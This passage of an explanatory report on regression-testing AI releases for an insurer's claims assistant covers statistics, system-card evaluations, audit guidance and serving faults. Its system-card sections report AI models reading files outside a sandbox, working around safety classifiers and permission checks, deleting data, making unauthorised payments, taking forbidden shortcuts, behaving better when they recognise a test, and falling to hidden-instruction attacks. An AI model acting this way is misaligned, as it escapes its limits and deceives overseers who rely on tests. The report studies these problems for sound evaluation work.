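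The firm has to choose the margin before it sees the results, or it could pick one that the candidate happens to meet. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and notes that regulators of clinical trials also require researchers to fix it in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of three points on 542 tasks, partly because the smallest gain from moving to a larger model was 5.2 points. For the claims assistant, the insurer could base the margin on how many more wrong answers it would accept. If policyholders ask 10,000 questions a month, a three-point margin allows up to 300 more.

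Losses within the margin can also add up over successive releases. If five releases each lose two points, the assistant ends up ten points worse, even though each release met a three-point margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version or setting a limit on the total decline.

### Related questions and repeated runs

The formulas so far assume independent questions. If the firm wrote ten questions about each of 100 policies, an assistant that misreads one policy may get several of the questions about it wrong. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

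For groups of m questions whose scores have an average correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten questions per policy and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 questions carry about as much information as 357 independent ones. In a paired comparison, the firm should apply the same correction to the differences between versions.

Asking each question several times also reduces the variance, but only the part that comes from the randomness of each answer. Averaging the marks over K runs divides that part by K and leaves the part that comes from the choice of questions unchanged. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, Miller shows that two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten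 answers to each of 100 questions are therefore not equivalent to 1,000 independent results.

Lowering the temperature would also make answers vary less, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. A lower temperature changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

### What an average hides

Repeated runs also measure consistency, which matters in itself and doesn't show up in an average score. If an assistant passes a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it passes eight runs in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). One assistant might have a 90% chance of passing each of 1,000 questions on every run, while another always passes 900 of them and always fails the other 100. Both average 90%, but over eight runs the first gets a perfect record on about 43% of the questions and the second on 90%.

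The second assistant is easier to manage, because the firm can find the 100 bad questions and send similar ones to a person. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws the same distinction and urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Its evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which ran each task five times on 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

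*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the gap on newer models with questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question.

If c of n runs are correct, the chance that k runs drawn from them are all correct is

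pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. A model that gets a question right in five of six runs scores 83% on a single try, but only 5/15, or 33%, on four tries. The exam's strictest measure multiplies this figure across the four questions in a family, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model, at the highest reasoning effort tested | Single try | All 16 tries in a family |
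|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires a model to pass a question on all 16 tries. This is lower than their single-try scores partly because 16 tries offer more chances to fail than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across questions, its single-try score of 97.8% would fall to about 70% over 16 tries. It scored 92.4% because it failed mostly on the same few questions each time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes passed.

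A change of settings can affect a model's consistency far more than its average score. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra lost 2.9 points on a single try but 18.1 points on the strict measure. A software firm that lowered the effort to save money and checked only the average score could miss most of the decline.

These figures don't predict how often a model fails on everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. The strict scores in the table have margins of error of four to eight points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The researchers calculated those margins by family because the questions within each family are related.

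Running every task dozens of times is expensive. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to the spread of pass rates across tasks, and its estimates from five runs per task closely followed the results from 80 runs.

### Checking many measures at once

A release report on the claims assistant might contain 40 measures, such as accuracy by type of claim, waiting times and refusals. If nothing has become worse and each measure independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. A team that investigates every alarm will waste time and may start to ignore alarms.

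The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of measures, so each has a limit of 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real declines harder to detect. The paired test for a three-point drop would need about 2,470 tasks instead of 1,020.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real declines. The tester sorts the results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. The smallest p-value must be no more than 5% / 40, the next no more than 5% / 39, and so on until one fails. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 5% / 40. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to 5%, which suits a first screening, where the firm will investigate each alarm before acting on it.

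Kübler and colleagues also combine the results of several benchmarks into one test. Pooling all the questions works best when a decline affects many tasks slightly, while looking for the largest standardised drop works better when it affects only one task.

If a candidate must pass non-inferiority tests on all 40 measures, Zhang and colleagues show that the firm can run each test at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. A candidate that is unacceptable on one measure has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. However, a good candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests would pass them all only about once in 7,500 attempts. The firm should therefore require proof of non-inferiority only on the measures that matter most, and use enough questions for each that a good candidate is likely to pass them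 all.

A firm needs to correct for multiple tests when it tries many candidates on the same questions and releases any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the limit, and found that at least one passed 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of candidates reduced that rate to 3.0%.

Repeated editing of a prompt carries a similar risk. *TAME* (2026) tested an automatic process that kept any edit that scored better on a small sample. On the test questions, 45% of the accepted edits brought no gain, and in seven of ten runs the prompt at some point scored more than two points below an earlier version. When the process required a gain of at least one standard error, no run had a drop that large. The stricter process accepted a third as many edits and ended with about the same improvement.

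### Faults that affect few requests

Larger samples are a poor way to catch rare faults. Suppose a platform fault affects 0.8% of requests, as one did in a real incident. The chance that n random requests all miss it is 0.992ⁿ, so the firm needs 373 requests for a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once.

A test can include requests affected by a fault and still not reveal it. If affected requests fail 20 percentage points more often than others, the roughly three affected requests among the 373 would add less than one failure on average. An assistant with a 70% pass rate would have about 112 failures in that sample even without the fault.

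The overall pass rate falls by 0.8% of 20 points, or 0.16 points. If the two versions disagree on 15% of tasks, as before, detecting this drop takes 6.18 × 0.15 / 0.0016², or about 360,000 paired tasks. Kübler and colleagues measured a disagreement rate of only 1.3% when they reran an unchanged model. Even at that rate, the firm would need about 32,000 paired tasks.

Such faults need targeted checks. If the fault leaves an unmistakable trace, such as a reply in the wrong alphabet, a program can search for that trace, and a few hundred requests will probably be enough. Otherwise, the platform's operator can compare results by server, hardware type or route, so that averaging doesn't hide the fault. Suppose one server in 125 is faulty and its pass rate has dropped from 70% to 50%. With a Bonferroni correction for 125 comparisons, about 200 requests to each server, or roughly 25,000 in total,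 would give an 80% chance of finding it. Only someone who can choose or record which server handles each request can run this test.

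## What the model provider tests

The software firm builds its claims assistant on a model that another company has already tested. For control CCC-02, the Cloud Security Alliance advises model providers to test every change to a model by validating its outputs, checking them for bias and running known benchmarks to look for regressions. Providers should automate much of this work, including reproducibility checks, and record the test inputs, expected behaviour and results. They should also set thresholds for measures such as accuracy, precision and fairness, and move a model to the next stage only if it meets them.

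The guidelines leave the choice of benchmarks and fairness measures to the provider, and that choice can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model that flags suspicious claims misjudges 5% of customers in each of two districts. It passes a test of equal accuracy, but if every error in one district is a false accusation and every error in the other is a missed fraud, it fails a test that compares rates of false accusation.

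Reproducibility checks can catch mistakes in the testing itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 disclosed an error in the company's earlier reports. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, had labelled some runs "without thinking", but the models were reasoning before they answered because a default setting had changed. The health scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also contained a mistake, because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. The company corrected the figures 19 days after publication.

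### What auditors look for

The Cloud Security Alliance has separate guidelines for auditors of model providers. An auditor first collects records of every release from model registries, training databases and deployment logs, and compares them with the change management system to see if any are missing. The auditor then inspects a sample of releases that includes major redesigns, small improvements, fine-tuned models and emergency releases, where a team in a hurry may have skipped a test.

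For each release in the sample, the auditor looks for benchmark results, fairness checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The records should contain enough detail to repeat the training, such as the dataset version, the settings and the random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices made in training). The auditor also looks for controls against data contamination, where test questions get into the training data.

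The model should have moved through research, alpha, beta and production. Alpha and beta are trial stages, usually with a small group of users and then a larger one. Research and product leads, governance boards, and the security, legal and safety teams should all have approved the release. Finally, the auditor reads the model card, which describes the model's intended use, its limitations and its performance for different groups of people. Large AI companies publish longer versions called system cards.

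The guidelines also recommend reporting known limitations and the uncertainty of the results. Providers report uncertainty inconsistently. OpenAI printed 95% confidence intervals beside Astra's scores on a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic bolded the best score in several of its security tables and noted that the bolding does not account for the margin of error.

### A candidate's tests in order

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), published after the company withdrew the GPT-4o update, describes its sequence of checks. Staff first ran a candidate model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers then spent time talking to it, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations covered dangerous requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Frontier models also went through red-teaming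 and tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the current model.

The system cards from September 2026 contain the same broad kinds of test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran capability tests on software engineering, mathematics, long documents, web research, computer use, professional work, health care and languages. The model scored higher than its predecessor on most of them, and on coding tasks it scored at least as high at about half the cost per task.

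The scoring rule can determine whether a new model scores above or below the one before it. HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, tends to give long replies higher scores because they have more chances to meet its criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 before this adjustment, 2.8 points below the older GPT-5.5. Its replies averaged 1,764 characters and GPT-5.5's averaged 2,313, so after the adjustment it scored 57.0, half a point above GPT-5.5. An application provider that needs thorough answers might prefer the unadjusted scores.

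Behaviour tests check how a model acts, such as whether it admits that it could not finish a task. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its answer ten times as often as Astra. Another test puts the model in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project software. Without special instructions, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Anthropic's behaviour tests include political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, so they cover part of what the Cloud Security Alliance means by bias checks.

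Experts who work with a model can find faults that fixed questions miss. Biologists and chemists tried an early version of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. They reported overoptimistic plans, errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from this early version, which may have made the faults worse. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch the errors, while others carried them into later work. Most policyholders could not challenge an answer about their cover like this. The experts also disagreed, with two chemists rating the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a third giving it zero out of four.

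Safety evaluations take up much of both cards. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, then judges its risk from the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Outside testers contribute to the decision and sometimes find problems that internal tests missed. One partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and the ability of models to improve AI themselves.

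Finally, providers test the model on real work. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5.1 before release, and monitoring caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. For Astra, OpenAI instead replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, keeping each conversation up to the final turn. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 1,000 comparisons. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords.

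According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations received the model first, and wider access was to follow within days.

### Which results can stop a release

Only some of these tests are blocking tests. Others track progress from one model to the next, and some lead to stronger safeguards.

| Test | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|
| Harm by malicious users (OpenAI, 2025) | Blocked the launch |
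| Hallucination and deception (OpenAI, 2025) | Mostly tracked progress |
| Alignment before internal use (OpenAI, 2026) | Blocks use inside the company |
| Ability to help make biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026) | Requires stronger safeguards, after which the release can go ahead |
| Factual errors that users flagged in earlier models (OpenAI, 2026) | Compared with the previous model, with no published pass mark |

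In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's 2026 results on deception and factual errors. The results do not include the score that would have stopped the release, so a customer cannot tell how strictly OpenAI applies the promise.

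Anthropic publishes some reference scores for dangerous abilities. On two long virology tasks, it considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic considers these results alongside other tests and expert opinion to reach an overall judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls such judgments "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have crossed the next biology threshold, but agrees with most of the decisions. A fixed cutoff would be easier for outsiders to check, but the decision would then depend entirely on a test that might be flawed. Anthropic plans to drop one of its biology tests because it doubts that the scores predict whether the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

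### Changes that interact

A new version of a model usually combines many changes. OpenAI tested small adjustments to GPT-4o's training separately, merged them and then tested the result. The April 2025 update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Together they weakened the main reward signal, the training score that had kept flattery in check, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have encouraged flattery.

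If A and B are the effects of two changes on some quality, their effect together is

A + B + I

where I is the interaction between them. Separate tests measure A and B but reveal nothing about I. Ten changes form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to test. Testing the merged model measures the total effect, but only on the qualities that the tests cover. OpenAI did test the merged GPT-4o, but none of its launch tests measured flattery.

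A model's safeguards can also affect its test results. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead. Gray Swan tested this arrangement with a program that hides malicious instructions in coding tasks. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1, compared with 0.3% on Claude Sonnet 5. But the older Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier attacks, so this result does not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune. Still, a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the weakness in the combination that customers receive. An extra layer of protection cut the success rate to 2.05%.

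### Contaminated and saturated benchmarks

Providers can guard against contamination like that in SWE-bench Verified by writing the test after training ends, as OpenAI did for two of Astra's behaviour tests. OpenAI also generated half of its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) with an attacking model that it had kept out of training. Anthropic avoids using the same prompts and detailed scenarios in both training and its alignment tests.

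A model with web access can also look up answers during a test. Anthropic's card includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very difficult questions. Such measures can keep the exact questions and answers away from a model, but a provider may still train it on similar tasks. The score is then a less reliable measure of how the model handles unfamiliar work, such as reading an insurer's policy for the first time.

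A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI also retired two security tests because recent models had saturated them. Saturation can also make a safety result hard to interpret. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that signals a risk of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured success against simulated people.

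Saturated benchmarks are still useful for regression testing. With two separate samples of 1,000 questions, a fall from 99% to 96% is more than four standard errors, while a fall from 70% to 67% is only about 1.4. A provider can therefore keep its old tests to detect losses and add harder ones to measure gains. OpenAI similarly tests each new model against jailbreaks that worked in earlier testing periods.

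### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a candidate behaving the same way in use as under test. Some recent models, however, write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation. The Astra system card includes results from Apollo Research, an outside testing group, which found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, given how often Astra recognised tests and that Apollo had only three days for testing.

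Anthropic's newest models show a similar trend. Its researchers examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects a choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

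A small outside experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task with an unusually obvious cue.

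Test recognition could reverse the result of a regression test. If a model recognises a share r of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

measured = r × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − r) × rate when it does not

Suppose a candidate has the two rates from Fable 5.2's experiment and recognises half the tests. Its measured rate is 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 34% = 20.5%. An approved version that takes the shortcut 25% of the time in every situation would look worse in testing but behave better in real use, where the candidate's rate would be 34%.

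Models recognise a test less often when it is more realistic. In OpenAI's replay of old coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, far below the rates Apollo found but still above the 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains the improvement, but doesn't rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Anthropic found internal signs of this in Mythos 5.1.

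### Why general tests cannot settle fitness for claims

The model provider can check that a model follows the documents it receives, calls tools correctly and reports when a search fails. But even perfect general tests would not show whether the model works well enough in the software firm's product, because the provider does not have the insurer's policies, the firm's instructions or the claim lookup, and does not know how much harm a wrong answer about gradual damage would do. The provider also cannot test for faults that another company introduces when serving the model.

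Instructions alone can change the result considerably. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, adding its standard rules about when to ask the user for permission cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An application provider that writes its own rules cannot assume it will get any of these rates. Anthropic also focuses its alignment tests on the model itself, with various instructions and tools, rather than on products such as its Claude app.

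Averages can also hide a decline in one field. Suppose insurance questions make up 2% of a provider's test set, and a candidate model becomes 20 points worse at them but one point better at everything else. The overall score would rise by about 0.6 points, so the model provider would see an improvement even though the software firm would see a serious regression.

Model providers can reply that they learn a lot about applications from usage data. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations in real use. It also tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations where users reported an error, checking whether the model repeats that error and whether it makes any error at all. Smaller releases also go through this accuracy test, including an October update (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026) and GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

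Some customers also test models on their own work before or at launch. During early testing of Claude Fable 5, the payments company Stripe used it to migrate a codebase of 50 million lines. Stripe told Anthropic that the model did in a day what would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin, tested Astra on an internal benchmark and reported the results in OpenAI's launch announcement. Anthropic's standard capability tests include FrontierCode, a coding test from Cognition.

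This evidence narrows the gap, most clearly for software development, but it is weaker for the claims assistant. Users can report only the errors they notice, so their reports leave out wrong answers they welcome, such as the one about gradual damage. Companies also choose which customer results to put in a launch announcement, so readers cannot tell how many other customers found a regression. OpenAI cautions that its replay of employees' coding tasks is better evidence of use inside the company than outside it.

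The software firm can help without sharing its private test questions. If it gets early access to a candidate model, it can run the questions itself and report only the scores and a few examples of failures.

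## What the orchestrated service provider tests

The claims assistant's model can pass all its maker's tests and still answer badly once another company serves it. The platform's operator therefore has to test serving fidelity (whether the platform delivers the model as its maker intended) and integration (whether the gateway, router, model and tools work together).

OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many competing hosts, sees the first problem at scale. Hosts that run the same weights at the same precision get different results, although in theory, as Clark (2025) writes in *Provider Variance*, their results should match. They differ because running a model for many customers involves far more than loading its weights.

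### How a platform can change the answers

Reduced numerical precision is one cause. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantising a model from 16 bits to 4 forces many slightly different weights to share a value. The operator can also quantise the intermediate results that the model stores and reuses as it writes, and the errors this introduces can build up over a long answer.

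The serving program can change a model's benchmark scores even when precision stays the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on six serving programs, with the same hardware, prompts and 16-bit precision. They set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst program was about 3.3 percentage points. The largest gap, the 16.6 points mentioned earlier, came from a small reasoning model that scored 78.5% on a mathematics test with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program.

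Individual answers changed more often than the scores would lead one to expect. Ollama and the reference program gave different answers to 27% of the questions in that test. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to default settings, which an engineer can correct, and partly to speed optimisations that alter rounding. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 points between programs, so a model provider's safety results may not hold on another company's platform.

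Other parts of the platform work on text. A language model reads one long string, so a chat template joins the messages into one and adds markers to show whose turn it is. A tool-call parser finds tool calls in the model's output and converts them into requests the application can run. Some platforms also have a semantic cache, which reuses a complete answer when a new question has a similar meaning to an old one.

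| Part of the platform | How it could spoil the claims assistant's answer | A test that could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | It omits the marker that opens the model's turn | Compare the final string with one from the model's maker |
| Tool-call parser | It discards a valid claim lookup because of an unusual label | Replay recorded tool calls and count how many survive |
| Sampling code | It drops the likeliest token | Compare the chosen tokens with those of a trusted copy |
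| Router | It sends short questions to servers meant for very long documents | Compare scores by server group |
| Semantic cache | It gives one policyholder an answer about another's policy | Ask similar questions that have different right answers |
| Filter | It blocks a question about turning off the gas | Send harmless questions that sound dangerous |
| Fallback model | A weaker model answers when the first is overloaded | Force the fallback and run the regression tests on it |

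### Guidance for platform operators and their auditors

Under CCC-02, the Cloud Security Alliance advises orchestrated service providers to test their deployment pipelines, the automated steps that put changes on the servers. The advice covers configuration as well as code, so providers should test a new routing rule even if the code hasn't changed.

The guidance recommends automated tests and canary releases, which it describes as a way to check behaviour on real work "without exposing users to risk". But a canary release only limits how many users are at risk, because some still receive the new version's answers. To avoid exposing any users, an operator can send copies of live requests to the new version and discard its replies, as long as the copies don't trigger real actions such as paying a claim.

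Operators should also test rollback whenever the pipeline runs. A rollback can fail if the new version has saved data in a format the old one cannot read. Operators should record test results for workflows, connections between components and versioning policies. If a policyholder complains about an answer from last month, good records would show which model version, template and serving program produced it.

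The Cloud Security Alliance's separate guidelines for auditors are more detailed. As with model providers, the auditor checks that the list of changes is complete, here against audit logs, gateway traffic reports and the register of plug-ins. The sample should include changes to caches, security filters, monitoring and workflow templates, and the auditor looks for evidence of these tests:

- End-to-end workflow tests follow a whole task. For the burst-pipe question, that means from the gateway to the model, through the claim lookup and back to the screen.
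- Compatibility tests check that existing connections still work across model versions. A new model might call the claim number "claim_id" where the old one used "claim_number".
- Schema validation checks that structured data has the required fields and types, so that a lookup without a claim number never reaches the insurer's system.
- Load tests measure response times and errors under heavy traffic.

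Auditors also check error handling, cache efficiency and rollback instructions. They check for approvals from the service's owners, the security team and the engineers who keep it running. If a change affects customers, auditors look for evidence that the operator told them.

Neither set of guidelines explicitly tells the operator to compare its answers with those of the model's maker. A platform could return well-formed data quickly and meet every item on the auditors' list while serving a damaged model.

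### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's own platform served degraded answers for several weeks in 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes them to three separate faults in the serving infrastructure. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs, and each type of chip needs its own optimisations.

The first fault was a routing error. On 5 August, the router began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across machines, accidentally increased that share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

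The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to make the servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Users who asked a question in English could find Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and programmers could get code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

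The third fault involved top-k, the step in which the sampling code finds the most likely tokens before choosing one. Claude is too large for one chip, so this step compares probabilities across many. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, moved some steps to 32 bits for speed. At 16 bits, 0.4000 and 0.4005 round to the same number, while at 32 bits the second is larger. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely one could be dropped from the list. The engineers added a workaround.

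On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released new sampling code that dealt with the precision problem, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate version of top-k that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared could depend on which operations ran before it, or on whether debugging tools were on.

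Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers never reproduced the fault in that model. It then switched to exact top-k, even though this was slightly slower.

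| Fault | Anthropic's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud's Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| Output corruption | Three models, share not published | No effect | No effect |
| Top-k bug | Haiku 3.5 and possibly two others, share not published | No effect | No effect |

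On its own API, Anthropic was both model provider and orchestrated service provider, and the faults arose in the second role. A software firm that used Claude through Bedrock would have avoided two of the three faults and most of the effects of the third, a routing error. Anthropic finished fixing that error on its own platform and Vertex AI while the fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

### Why benchmarks and canaries missed the faults

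Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also made spot checks, and the company released new versions to small canary groups first. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but at first the reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August.

One reason, as calculated earlier, is that a fault in 0.8% of requests barely moves an average score. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On a programming benchmark, for example, the model might delete a stray Thai character after the code fails to run and then pass the test, whereas a chat user would see the character.

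A benchmark can also miss a fault if it sends requests in a different pattern from real traffic. The top-k bug, for example, depended on batch size. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which was ordinary and did not alter the model or the sampling code.

The overlap made diagnosis harder because the three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. Anthropic's privacy rules protected users by restricting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, but this also left engineers with few examples to reproduce the bugs from.

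Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken servers, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing on those systems addresses the routing error directly, because tests on a separate machine don't pass through the live router. The company also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and began work on tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It still asks users to report problems, which is sensible because user complaints started the investigation.

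### Moonshot's test for other companies' platforms

Anthropic could repair its own servers, but the maker of an open-weight model has less control because anyone can host the weights. Users of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models complained about unreliable tool calls, and the company found large differences between hosts. It responded with the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test that sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

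The first measure checks whether the host's model calls a tool at the right times, treating Moonshot's service as correct. Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made. Recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The score, called F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Moonshot's service calls a tool on 1,000 requests, and a host calls one on 900 of those and on 200 others, the host's precision is 900 / 1,100, or 82%, its recall is 90%, and its F1 is 86%. The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls that have valid arguments.

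Answers from Moonshot's own service vary from run to run, so even its own runs don't match each other perfectly. In repeated runs on the K2-0905 model, the service averaged an F1 of 84%, with a low of 82.7%, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. For the K2 Thinking model, the average was 76% and the threshold is 73%.

| Service running K2-0905, 15 November 2025 | Tool calls | Trigger F1 | Schema accuracy |
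|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

The two measures detect different faults. Every tool call from Groq was valid, but its model often differed from Moonshot's on when to call a tool. Together's model called tools at acceptable times, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. Nebius made only half as many calls as Moonshot. On a host like that, the claims assistant might describe a claim's progress without looking it up.

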